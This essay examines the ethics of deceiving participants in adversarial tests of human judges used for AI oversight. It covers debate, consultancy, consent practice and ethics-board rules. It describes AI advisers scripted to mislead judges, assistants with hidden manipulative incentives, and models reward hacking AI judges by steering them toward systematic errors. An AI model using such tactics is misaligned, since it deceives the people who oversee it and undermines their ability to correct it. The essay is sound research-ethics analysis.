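# The ethics of deceiving participants in adversarial tests of human judges

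## Why testing a judge means misleading people

In an adversarial judge experiment, researchers show people arguments designed to mislead them and count how often they choose a wrong answer. AI safety researchers run these experiments because several proposals for supervising advanced AI give a person the final word, and they do not yet know how easily a capable system could talk that person into a mistake. The ethical difficulty is that the researchers cause the errors they want to count.

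Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the outputs that people prefer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) notes that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Researchers are looking for better ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, work they call scalable oversight.

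### Debate and the single adviser

One such method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

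*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow both. The possible points and counterpoints form a very large tree, and a debate traces a single path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters are good enough to choose the strongest argument available to them.

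The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They did prove a theorem about an idealised version, which replaces the human judge, who can make mistakes, with a fast algorithm that checks without error. If the algorithm checks a single system's answers directly, it can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

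The other set-up, which the papers call consultancy, has a single adviser. The judge sees two possible answers and questions the adviser, whom the researchers have assigned to argue for one of them, and half the time that answer is wrong. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the judge depends on one source, the source may be working against the judge, and no opponent is there to object. An ordinary model might learn to mislead people because they reward it for doing so, whereas here the researchers order the adviser to. The even split keeps the comparison with debate fair, since it gives the judge no reason to favour the adviser's side before the argument begins.

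Both set-ups depend on the judge. Irving and Askell compared debate to an amplifier. A judge who will give up a bias once somebody points it out can reach answers they could not have reached alone, while a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates these two kinds of judge, and did not know which side of it people fall on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) warned that there may be topics or types of argument on which people keep making mistakes however often somebody corrects them.

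### Average error and worst-case error

A judge's average error is the probability of picking the wrong answer, averaged over the questions and arguments that ordinarily come up. The worst-case error is the highest probability of a wrong answer that an arguer can bring about with any argument available to it, and it can be much higher than the average. Suppose judges go wrong on 2 of every 100 ordinary combinations of question and argument, and always on the same 2, so their average error is 2%. An arguer that has learned which combinations these are, and can steer the conversation towards them, can make the judge wrong every time.

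UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gives a more formal version. It assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. What this implies about safety depends heavily on μ, which could be the distribution of questions people normally receive or the one that results once debaters have trained to win. Trained debaters might direct nearly all of their questions into the small fraction that people get wrong, in which case a low ε on natural questions would be little evidence of safety.

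An AI system can mislead a judge without wishing to deceive. Irving and Askell noted that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highest, yet could still learn to exploit people's biases. Something similar already happens when the judge is a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that training a model against an AI judge ends with the judge wrongly giving high reward, and that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

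Researchers can estimate a judge's average error by surveying ordinary arguments, but they can't measure the worst-case error this way because no one can list every argument a capable system might produce. Instead, they build the most misleading arguments they can, show them to judges, and record the highest error rate they cause. The true worst case is at least as bad and may be much worse, so a weak search can make judges seem more reliable than they are. Irving and Askell warned that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters could lead researchers to conclude that honesty wins, when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Human debaters may also lie badly because they dislike doing it.

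Researchers have so far made only limited searches for dishonest strategies that mislead human judges. Michael and colleagues hired members of a university debating team, but conceded that strong dishonest strategies might exist that their debaters never found. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, say that their results concern the average case, because their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to an attack by rewriting one side of debates about detective stories to exploit known weaknesses, such as a liking for jargon or length. They tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The debates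 they kept shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. This still falls far short of testing judges against an arguer trained to find whatever works, because the study used only four scripted tactics.

AI judges seem to be a poor replacement for people in these tests. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate but brought weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda accordingly calls for testing these methods on human participants. Screening of the kind Liu and colleagues used reduces the number of bad arguments that people have to read, but people still have to read some misleading ones.

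Researchers can count a judge's verdict as an error only if they know the right answer. So whenever they assign an arguer a wrong answer to defend, they know they are exposing the judge to a case for something false.

### Lies, deception and omission

Whether this makes the researchers deceivers depends on the difference between lying and deceiving. In *Experimental methods* (2026), the economist Uri Gneezy defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whatever its effect on the listener. He says a statement deceives when it changes the listener's beliefs in a way the speaker believes to be untrue. In his example, a man of 58 lies if he tells a stranger that his age is closer to 40 than to 50. If he says it is closer to 50 than to 40, he tells the truth, but the stranger may well conclude that he is in his late forties, in which case he has deceived the stranger without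 lying.

Scholars disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. Gneezy quotes the economist John Hey, who saw "a world of difference" between not telling participants things and telling them the wrong things, and called only the latter deception. Gneezy also cites Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann, who found a consensus across disciplines that withholding the hypothesis or the range of experimental conditions should not count as deception. Liu and colleagues withheld this sort of information. They asked their judges about bias only after the verdict, because a judge who has just read a question about bias will start looking for it.

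An omission is more troubling when it accompanies a true statement. A researcher might tell judges, "Your adviser has read the whole story," without adding that the adviser may have orders to defend the wrong answer. The researcher knows that most judges would take this as a reason to trust the adviser, so the omission can still do harm even though the statement is true.

An even more important distinction is who does the misleading. Suppose the researchers truthfully tell a judge that half of all advisers argue for the wrong answer. The adviser then makes up a motive for a character in the story, and the judge believes it. The judge now has a false belief about the story but still understands what kind of conversation this is. Such an adviser is a disclosed adversary, like a poker player who bluffs. If the researchers instead describe the adviser as a tool already checked for accuracy, that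 is deception by the experimenter, in which the researchers themselves cause a false belief about the study, its purpose, its payments or the adviser's role.

In much of the work on debate, judges have known that they might be misled, as poker players know that their opponents might bluff. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants who served as both debaters and judges, so the judges knew the debater's role from experience. Irving and Askell proposed replacing AI debaters with people, much as in the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person plays the part of a machine, but they specified that the replacement would not be secret.

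Disclosure does not solve the whole problem, however. A judge who knew the rules can still go home believing something false, and the researchers made that likely. It makes little difference whether the AI adviser "believes" its own statements, the test under Gneezy's definition of a lie, because the people who gave it the assignment know which answer is wrong. Disclosure does mean that the judge has accepted a known risk.

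The formal version of that acceptance is informed consent, a person's agreement to take part in a study after the researchers have explained what it involves and what the risks are. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. In a debriefing after the study, the researchers explain what they did and which of the things they told or showed participants were false.

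Studies differ in how they handle consent, ethical review and debriefing. Carro and colleagues obtained consent from every participant and approval from an ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires. Liu and colleagues also obtained consent, but their university's board decided that the study did not formally count as research on human subjects and did not review it. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer at the end of every session to help them improve, which also served as a basic debriefing.

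### An example study

Suppose a research group recruits 300 judges online. Each judge answers 4 questions with the help of an AI adviser, for a total of 1,200 sessions. The researchers know the right answers, but the judges do not. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in 600 randomly chosen sessions and the right answer in the other 600.

The measurement needs the honest half of the sessions. With two answers to choose from, a judge who rejected all advice would get every misleading session right and every honest session wrong, while a judge who accepted all advice would do the reverse. Both would be right about half the time over the whole study, so only a score above that shows any ability to tell good advice from bad. The error rate in the 600 misleading sessions matters most for safety, provided that the judges do reasonably well in the honest ones.

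Because the researchers assign answers at random, some judges would face misleading advisers more often than others. About 19 of the 300 judges would never meet one, and about 19 would meet one in all four sessions. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers defending the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. At that rate, the example study would end with 240 wrong verdicts, all of which the researchers had deliberately made possible.

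The designer has to decide whether the invitation tells people that half of the advisers argue for the wrong answer, says only that advisers "can be mistaken", or gives no warning. This choice affects what the ethics board will require and where the results can be published, since most economics journals refuse studies that deceive participants. Some designers will be tempted to avoid the issue of warnings by testing working reviewers who never agreed to take part. The designer also has to choose the subject matter and the tactics the attacker may use. A wrong belief about who stole a necklace in a detective story won't harm the judge, but a wrong belief about a drug dose might. An attacker free to use flattery, invented evidence or threats will find weaknesses that a more restrained one misses. Finally, the designer has to plan what happens after the fourth question. By then nearly every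 judge will have heard a skilled argument for something untrue, and a single line on the screen saying so may not undo its effect.

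## What to tell the judges beforehand

The designer of the example study has to decide how much to tell judges before they meet an adviser. The most open option is to explain that a coin flip decides whether the adviser defends the right answer or the wrong one. A vaguer option is to warn judges only that some of the adviser's claims may be false. Under authorised deception, judges agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them about some details, without learning which. The least open option is a cover story, in which the researchers tell judges something untrue about the task itself. The choice affects both what researchers can learn from a judge's mistakes and what the judge has agreed to.

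### From full disclosure to a cover story

Full disclosure is easiest when judges see both sides of a question. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 online participants four hard questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question an AI assistant before answering. Half of them first read two arguments from the assistant, one for each answer. The researchers told them in the instructions that only one answer could be right, so at least one argument had to contain a flaw, such as bad logic or an invented fact. These judges knew what each argument was for and that one answer was wrong. They could still end up believing something false about medicine, but the researchers had not misled them about the study.

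Every participant also read a general warning that the assistant was "right most of the time, but not always". The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four each participant saw. They did not reveal that figure, but they used a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood the warning. Again nobody was deceived about the assistant, and any wrong answer of its own was a real mistake.

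The same words would mislead judges in the example study, where the adviser is told to defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions. Even the milder "can be mistaken" suggests an honest adviser that sometimes makes mistakes, so it would be deceptive in Gneezy's sense although it is true. An honest general warning would have to mention that the adviser may have instructions to defend a wrong answer.

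In authorised deception, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* defines it, researchers tell people before they volunteer that the description of the procedures will not be accurate, or that some features of the study may mislead them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a study in which 1,035 people asked an AI assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden incentive, which was harmful to the user in some cases and benign in others. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across all conditions, the ratings moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other.

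An ethics board approved the study, but its consent form did not meet that definition. The researchers wrote that they would "not describe all study details up front" and would explain more at the end. They listed "mild persuasive language" among the risks. Participants could tell from the form that the researchers were leaving something out, but had no reason to think that the assistant might be working against them. They were therefore deceived about the assistant's purpose, although they had agreed only to an incomplete description.

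The adviser's prompt in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes something closer to real authorisation. The researchers told the AI adviser that the user had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and knew the adviser might be lying. The prompt is weaker evidence than the waiver itself, because researchers also write prompts to get a model to cooperate. But if the description is accurate, these participants knew what kind of deception to expect, just not the details.

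*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a false cover story. Fifty online participants believed they were doing an ordinary rating task, in which they read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each. After some choices, they had to justify their pick. Four times per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants noticed and objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

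Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who described the trick had not objected to any of them. Whether or not participants noticed, the researcher had lied to them about their own choices. Wu could hardly have avoided the lie, because participants who expect swaps will check for them, leaving nothing to measure. That reason doesn't apply to the example study, because its adviser can mislead a judge about a detective story even if the judge knows about the adviser's orders.

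### How much warnings change behaviour

Researchers often worry that people who expect deception will behave differently. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a teaching page on research ethics, cites Kimmel (1996) for the view that forewarning probably does not influence responses. In its example, students who join a volunteer pool learn only that some of the department's studies may involve deception, not which ones. Warnings about a specific conversation, given before or during it, seem to influence responses more.

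Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people, in five groups of 30, plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate users at ten points. At one point, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. The researchers counted how often people in each group chose what the chatbot steered them toward.

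| Warning | Steers followed | Significantly below no warning? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% | No (p = 0.073) |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | No (p = 0.073) |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | Yes (p = 0.004) |
| Live warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% | No (p = 0.147) |

Briefings cut compliance by about 12 percentage points. Groups of 30 are too small to distinguish a drop of that size reliably from chance, but the result doesn't show that briefings do nothing. The dismissable warning did not do significantly better than the briefings, so the experiment doesn't establish that timing is what matters. Oddly, people hardly ever used a button for flagging manipulative messages. Four in five never flagged any, and the live warnings changed people's choices without making them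 flag more.

Labelling individual messages had a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an adapted version of the manipulative assistant in Shen and colleagues' study. After the assistant's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

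However, these labels were unrealistically good. The researchers had the assistant choose a tactic before writing each reply and used that choice as the label. When a language model had to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human annotators. The 78% is therefore better read as what near-perfect labelling might achieve than as a forecast for a real product.

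Vaguer labels can fail altogether. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" tags on products did not adequately alert people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The researchers suspect that shoppers saw the tag without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. If so, a useful warning has to be about the adviser's aims. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) includes an experiment in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI, while others read the warning together with the AI's specific motives. The designer of the example study could use this comparison to find out how much it matters that judges know the adviser's assignment, beyond being generally cautious.

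Poonsiriwong et al. and Smith et al. scored people only on how they responded to manipulation, so someone who had become suspicious of everything would have looked very well protected in either experiment. The 600 honest sessions in the example study would reveal such a judge.

### What the stated odds do to the result

Instructions about how often the adviser is right affect even a perfectly rational judge. Suppose the adviser produces a convincing argument in 80% of the sessions where it is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. A convincing argument is then 80/60, or 4/3, times as likely to come from a right adviser as from a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply their starting odds that the adviser is right by 4/3.

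Two judges see the same argument, and both reason correctly. One starts from even odds that the adviser is right and ends at 4 to 3, or 57% confidence. The other has read that the adviser is right 90% of the time, and so starts at 9 to 1 and ends at 12 to 1, or 92%.

The difference is starker when the argument is unconvincing. Unconvincing arguments appear in 20% of sessions where the adviser is right and 40% of sessions where the adviser is wrong, so seeing one should halve the judge's odds that the adviser is right. The judge who started at even odds is then 33% confident in the adviser and should choose the other answer, while the judge who started at 9 to 1 is still 82% confident and should go along with the adviser. The table shows the results if each judge always picks the answer that seems more likely.

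| How often the judge expects the adviser to be right | Confidence after a convincing argument | Confidence after an unconvincing argument | Errors when the adviser is wrong | Errors when the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 92% | 82% | 100% | 0% |

In the example study, judges who know that the adviser is right half the time would make 360 errors in the 600 misleading sessions. If the researchers falsely told them that it was right 90% of the time, they would make 600 errors. A reader might conclude that the attacker was irresistible, when the judges had only believed what the researchers told them. With these numbers, judges who expect the adviser to be right more than two-thirds of the time should follow it however weak its argument. The experiment then measures their trust in the researchers' statement, not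 their ability to spot a bad argument.

An error rate therefore means little without a description of what the judges expected. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose wrongly in 22% of sessions with a single adviser and 12% of debates. That study assigned the adviser's answer at random, as did *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. A judge who always followed the adviser would have been right about 50% of the time in these experiments, but 75% of the time in the one by Recchia and colleagues.

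Their participants did slightly worse than that, at 71%, although they were not following blindly. After talking to the assistant, they typically multiplied their odds on its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference but still moved towards the wrong answers. Participants who had read arguments for both sides moved less towards the assistant's answer. They were also more accurate when it was wrong, though this comparison was exploratory and their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

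### Whether disclosure spoils the experiment

Shen and colleagues told participants that they were withholding details to keep the results valid. The argument is that warned judges are on guard in a way that ordinary users are not, so the experiment measures the wrong thing. How strong this argument is depends on what judges would know in real use.

Anyone who judges a real debate between two AI systems can see that the systems are defending opposing answers and that at least one of them must be wrong. Hiding this from judges in an experiment would make the test less realistic, because the people they stand in for would know it.

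The objection is much stronger for a single adviser. People who ask an assistant for help do not normally suspect that it has been told to mislead them, and studies of manipulation by language models, such as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), are partly about what might happen to such people. Professional evaluators may also be too trusting. Recchia and colleagues suggest that they might assume a model is highly competent because otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it. Judges who know that half of all advisers defend a wrong answer have no reason to assume this, so full disclosure removes a bias that could do serious harm in practice. The resulting error rate probably understates how often trusting users would go wrong.

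But researchers can study trusting judges without lying to them. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were told truthfully that the AI's answers were usually but not always correct, and 75% of them were. The research left the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer.

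The designer of the example study could do the same by making the adviser right more often and saying so, but this would require a larger sample. To keep 600 misleading sessions while the adviser is right 75% of the time, the study needs 2,400 sessions, or 600 judges instead of 300. At 90%, it needs 6,000 sessions and 1,500 judges. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant in their first experiment £18.16 for four questions and some follow-up tests. At that rate, the bill for participants rises from about £5,400 to £10,900 at 75%, or £27,200 at 90%. For many research groups, avoiding deception will be worth doubling the budget. At 75%, the average judge also meets one misleading session instead of two.

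These judges would still know that a wrong adviser was wrong on purpose, which may put them more on guard than expecting honest mistakes would. If they still go wrong in 40% of misleading sessions, the researchers have already shown a serious weakness, and deceiving people to find a higher number would add little. Authorised deception is best justified when the informed judges go wrong in only 5% of those sessions, because that result doesn't show that unsuspecting users are safe.

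### Consenting to be deceived

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* argues that authorised deception is compatible with the spirit of the informed consent requirement, because people who object to being misled can decline to take part. It concedes that their consent cannot be *fully* informed, since the deception works only if they lack some of the information. In its example, a trial of the stimulant dexamfetamine, the researchers wrote in the consent form that some information or instructions "may be inaccurate". The paper suggests that even this warning does not go far enough.

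A sensible test is whether knowing the hidden detail might have changed the person's decision to take part. A judge who has agreed to talk to an adviser that may lie will hardly care whether it lies in the second session or the fourth, but might care a great deal about how the researchers use personal information. Participants in the study by Shen and colleagues filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values and life goals. In some conditions, the researchers passed the answers to the assistant so that it could tailor its manipulation to each person. The consent form mentioned the questionnaires but not this use of them. Agreeing to be misled about "some details" would not obviously cover that use.

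*Honesty in Human Subject Research* proposes that researchers name the part of the study in which deception may occur and promise to be honest about everything else. In the example study, the form might read: "The adviser may defend a wrong answer and may invent evidence. We will not tell you how often this happens. Everything we tell you about your pay, your data and your right to leave is true." Judges then have a fair idea of what they are accepting but remain unsure about any given session. The paper admits that choosing the level of detail takes judgement. A form that is too vague doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to, and one that is too specific may make the results unreliable.

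Before the study, researchers can also use the "assumed consent" technique, which Athabasca University describes. They explain the whole study, including the deception, to people who will not take part, and ask whether they would have agreed to take part. The university advises against going ahead if more than perhaps 5% would refuse. Five refusals among 100 people are compatible with a true refusal rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so a designer who takes the threshold seriously needs to ask several hundred people. The people surveyed cannot consent on a judge's behalf, however many of them agree.

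The survey also has to describe the actual procedure. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews in which only one person, a psychiatrist, thought deception was intrinsically unethical in any research. But the interviewees reached no consensus on any of the specific ways of deceiving trial patients that the researchers presented.

Even a well-written consent form may affect who takes part. If the people most wary of deception decline, the remaining judges may be more trusting than the public, and their error rate may be higher than the public's would be. If the form mostly attracts people who enjoy catching liars, the error rate may be too low. The researchers should at least record how many people declined after reading the form.

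## What psychology's codes and ethics boards require

The designer of the example study will normally need an ethics board's approval before recruiting any judges. Many of the standards boards apply to deception come from arguments psychologists had about their own experiments, especially Stanley Milgram's.

In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers they were in a study of memory and punishment. An experimenter instructed them to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other person was an accomplice who received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts, and many were visibly distressed. The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had failed to protect the volunteers' dignity, and that the experience might damage their self-image and their trust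 in authority. Milgram replied that he had explained the deception to them afterwards, and that 84% of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire were glad to have taken part.

In 1967, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman accepted that psychologists probably could not study many important problems without deception. But he warned that each deceptive study made potential participants more distrustful, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes."

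Psychologists went on deceiving participants anyway. Hertwig and Ortmann compiled the counts in *Deception in Experiments* (2008). In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, about half of all articles involved deception in 1965, 73% in 1978 and about 30% in 1989. In the 1990s, the share was between a third and two-fifths.

### The psychological association's conditions

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) is an amended version of its 2002 code. Its general principles are ideals that the association does not enforce. Under one of them, psychologists who use deception have "a serious obligation" to consider whether they need it and to correct any mistrust or harm it causes. The specific conditions are in two enforceable standards, 8.07 on deception and 8.08 on debriefing.

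Standard 8.07 allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's expected scientific, educational or applied value is significant enough to justify the deception and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and they must let participants withdraw their data.

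Standard 8.08 also applies to studies that don't deceive participants. Psychologists must give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and must take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If they delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, they must take steps to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the study has harmed someone, they must try to minimise the harm.

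The duty to correct known misconceptions matters a great deal in a judge experiment. The researchers in the example study record every verdict, so they know which judges chose a wrong answer. Even if they fully disclosed the adviser's role, they would still have to address the 240 errors.

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft replacement for the current code, may narrow this duty. It would require psychologists to correct misconceptions that participants express about the research, which would not obviously cover a judge who never mentions a false belief about a drug dose. The draft also drops the requirement that a deceptive study's value be significant. Even modest value would be enough if honest methods could not achieve it.

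The association does not seem to have adopted the draft. The Ethics Code Task Force (2025), which is revising the code, received more than 2,650 comments and expected to publish another version for comment. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, still lists a session on the "current draft". The designer should therefore work from Standards 8.07 and 8.08.

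### The American federal rules

In the United States, boards also apply the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), contains the current version. Under the Common Rule, researchers who want to deceive people can either qualify for an exemption or ask a board to change the normal consent requirements.

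The federal exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study may deceive participants about its nature or purposes only through authorised deception, meaning that they agree beforehand, after being told they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" these things.

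A federal advisory committee interprets "brief" in these conditions as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day (HHS, 2017). Four short conversations with an adviser would qualify if each judge had them on the same day. The freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues worked for about 16 hours each, which would be too long. Researchers may collect data over a longer period, so they could ask judges a month later what they still believe.

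In one of the committee's examples of agreeing to deception, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal. They do not know that the study is about tipping, or that the researchers have randomly decided whether to suggest a service charge. They know only that the researchers will reveal certain aspects of the study at the end, which is little more than the participants in the study by Shen and colleagues learned. A judge who agrees on those terms has not knowingly agreed to meet a lying adviser. A careful board should insist that the consent form include the word "misled", even if the committee would accept less.

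In one example that does not qualify for the exemption, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team poses as a possible date and rejects them. The students know in advance that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee expects many of them to feel shame or humiliation, both at the rejection and at the explanation afterwards. Learning that a chatbot lied about a detective story is much less painful. Still, if judges in a pilot study said they felt humiliated, the researchers would have reason to expect embarrassment and could no longer use the exemption.

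The committee is less clear about what counts as deception. It approves a study in which students try to solve an unsolvable word puzzle, but does not discuss whether this misleads them.

If a study does not qualify for the exemption, a board can still approve changes to the consent process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions for this:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
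- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the change.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in another form.
- The change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants receive additional relevant information afterwards.

Minimal risk means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. People encounter misleading arguments every day, so most experiments with human judges on harmless topics should meet this condition.

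An ethics board may let researchers omit or alter particular items in a consent form, such as the explanation of the study's purpose. Researchers must still give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, unless the board waives informed consent altogether.

The federal conditions are stricter than the association's in some respects and looser in others.

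| | Standards 8.07 and 8.08 | Common Rule, with changed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No deception about research likely to cause pain or severe distress | No more than minimal risk |
| Honest alternative | None that is effective and feasible | Study not practicable without the change |
| Value | Significant enough to justify the deception | Important enough to justify the risks |
| Explanation afterwards | Required by the end of data collection | Required "whenever appropriate" |
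| Withdrawal of data | Participants must have the option | No such condition |

### The example study before a board

If the researchers tell judges about the coin flip, they are not deceiving anyone about the study, so standard 8.07 does not apply. The study probably also qualifies for the federal exemption if the questions are harmless. The researchers would still have to correct wrong answers under standard 8.08.

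Researchers might describe the adviser to judges as a tool already checked for accuracy. If they have not asked the judges for permission to mislead them, the exemption is unavailable and an ethics board has to decide.

The board might first consider the study's scientific value. Measuring how easily AI can fool the people who supervise it is a serious purpose, but the board can still ask why the researchers need so many errors, because the Common Rule prohibits exposing participants to unnecessary risk. With 600 misleading sessions and an error rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, treating the sessions as independent. With 300 sessions, it is about 5.5 points. The researchers should be able to explain why the extra precision justifies another 120 wrong verdicts.

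Ethics boards are mostly not responsible for judging whether a study's results could be dangerous. If the attacker discovers an unusually effective way to fool people, fraudsters might copy it from the published paper. But boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks of the research, so the researchers will have to decide separately how much detail to publish.

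A board's best reason to refuse is that the researchers have an honest alternative. They could make the adviser right 75% of the time and tell judges so, which would add about £5,500 to what they pay participants. Few boards would accept that cost as proof that an honest study is not feasible. The researchers would have a stronger case if they had already run the honest version and found few errors, and a board could reasonably make its approval depend on that result.

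The false description also must not hide anything that would lead a reasonable person to refuse to take part. Someone who agrees to discuss a detective story with a tool described as reliable might well have agreed knowing that it would lie, but someone who agrees to ask it about their own illness probably would not have. If the board thinks a reasonable person would want to know about the lying, it cannot approve the form as a mere alteration of consent.

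A study with a calm adviser and a fictional crime should easily stay within the limit on distress. The limit would rule out deceiving judges about an attacker if the researchers could expect its threats to cause severe distress. Boards should therefore ask to see the attacker's instructions and some sample conversations, because an AI adviser can improvise and its instructions alone don't show what judges will read.

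Deciding when to explain the deception is harder. If researchers explain everything as soon as a judge finishes, that judge may tell others who have not yet started, especially when participants share online forums. Standard 8.07 allows researchers to wait until data collection ends, but if recruitment takes three weeks, the first judges would spend that time believing what the adviser told them. This hardly matters with a detective story, but with medical questions the researchers should correct the facts immediately, even if they explain the cover story later. They also need a way to reach judges who close the browser window halfway through, since a debriefing on the last page would miss the people most likely to have been upset.

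Letting judges withdraw their data can bias the result, because judges who were fooled may be more embarrassed and so more likely to withdraw. If withdrawals removed 30 of the 240 wrong verdicts and none of the right ones, the error rate in misleading sessions would fall from 40% to 36.8%. The researchers cannot ethically prevent these withdrawals, but they can report how many people withdrew. They also need to be able to find a judge's data to delete it. One solution is to offer withdrawal on the debriefing page and remove the link between names and answers only afterwards.

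A refusal need not be final, because the Common Rule requires the board to give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond. The board can also require changes as a condition of approval, which in this case would probably mean telling judges more.

### Review at universities and inside companies

Not all research has to follow these rules. The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. HHS considered extending it to some research without federal funding but dropped the idea, according to Relias Media's *HHS Issues Final Rule for Research, Common Rule Changes*. Many American universities apply similar review to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. A company that pays for its own experiment on human judges often doesn't have to follow these rules.

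The psychological association's standards bind only its members and psychologists whose licensing boards or employers have adopted them. A machine-learning engineer who runs a judge experiment usually belongs to neither group. The draft code would require psychologists working independently of an institution to follow standards comparable to those for federal or board-approved studies, but it would not bind engineers either.

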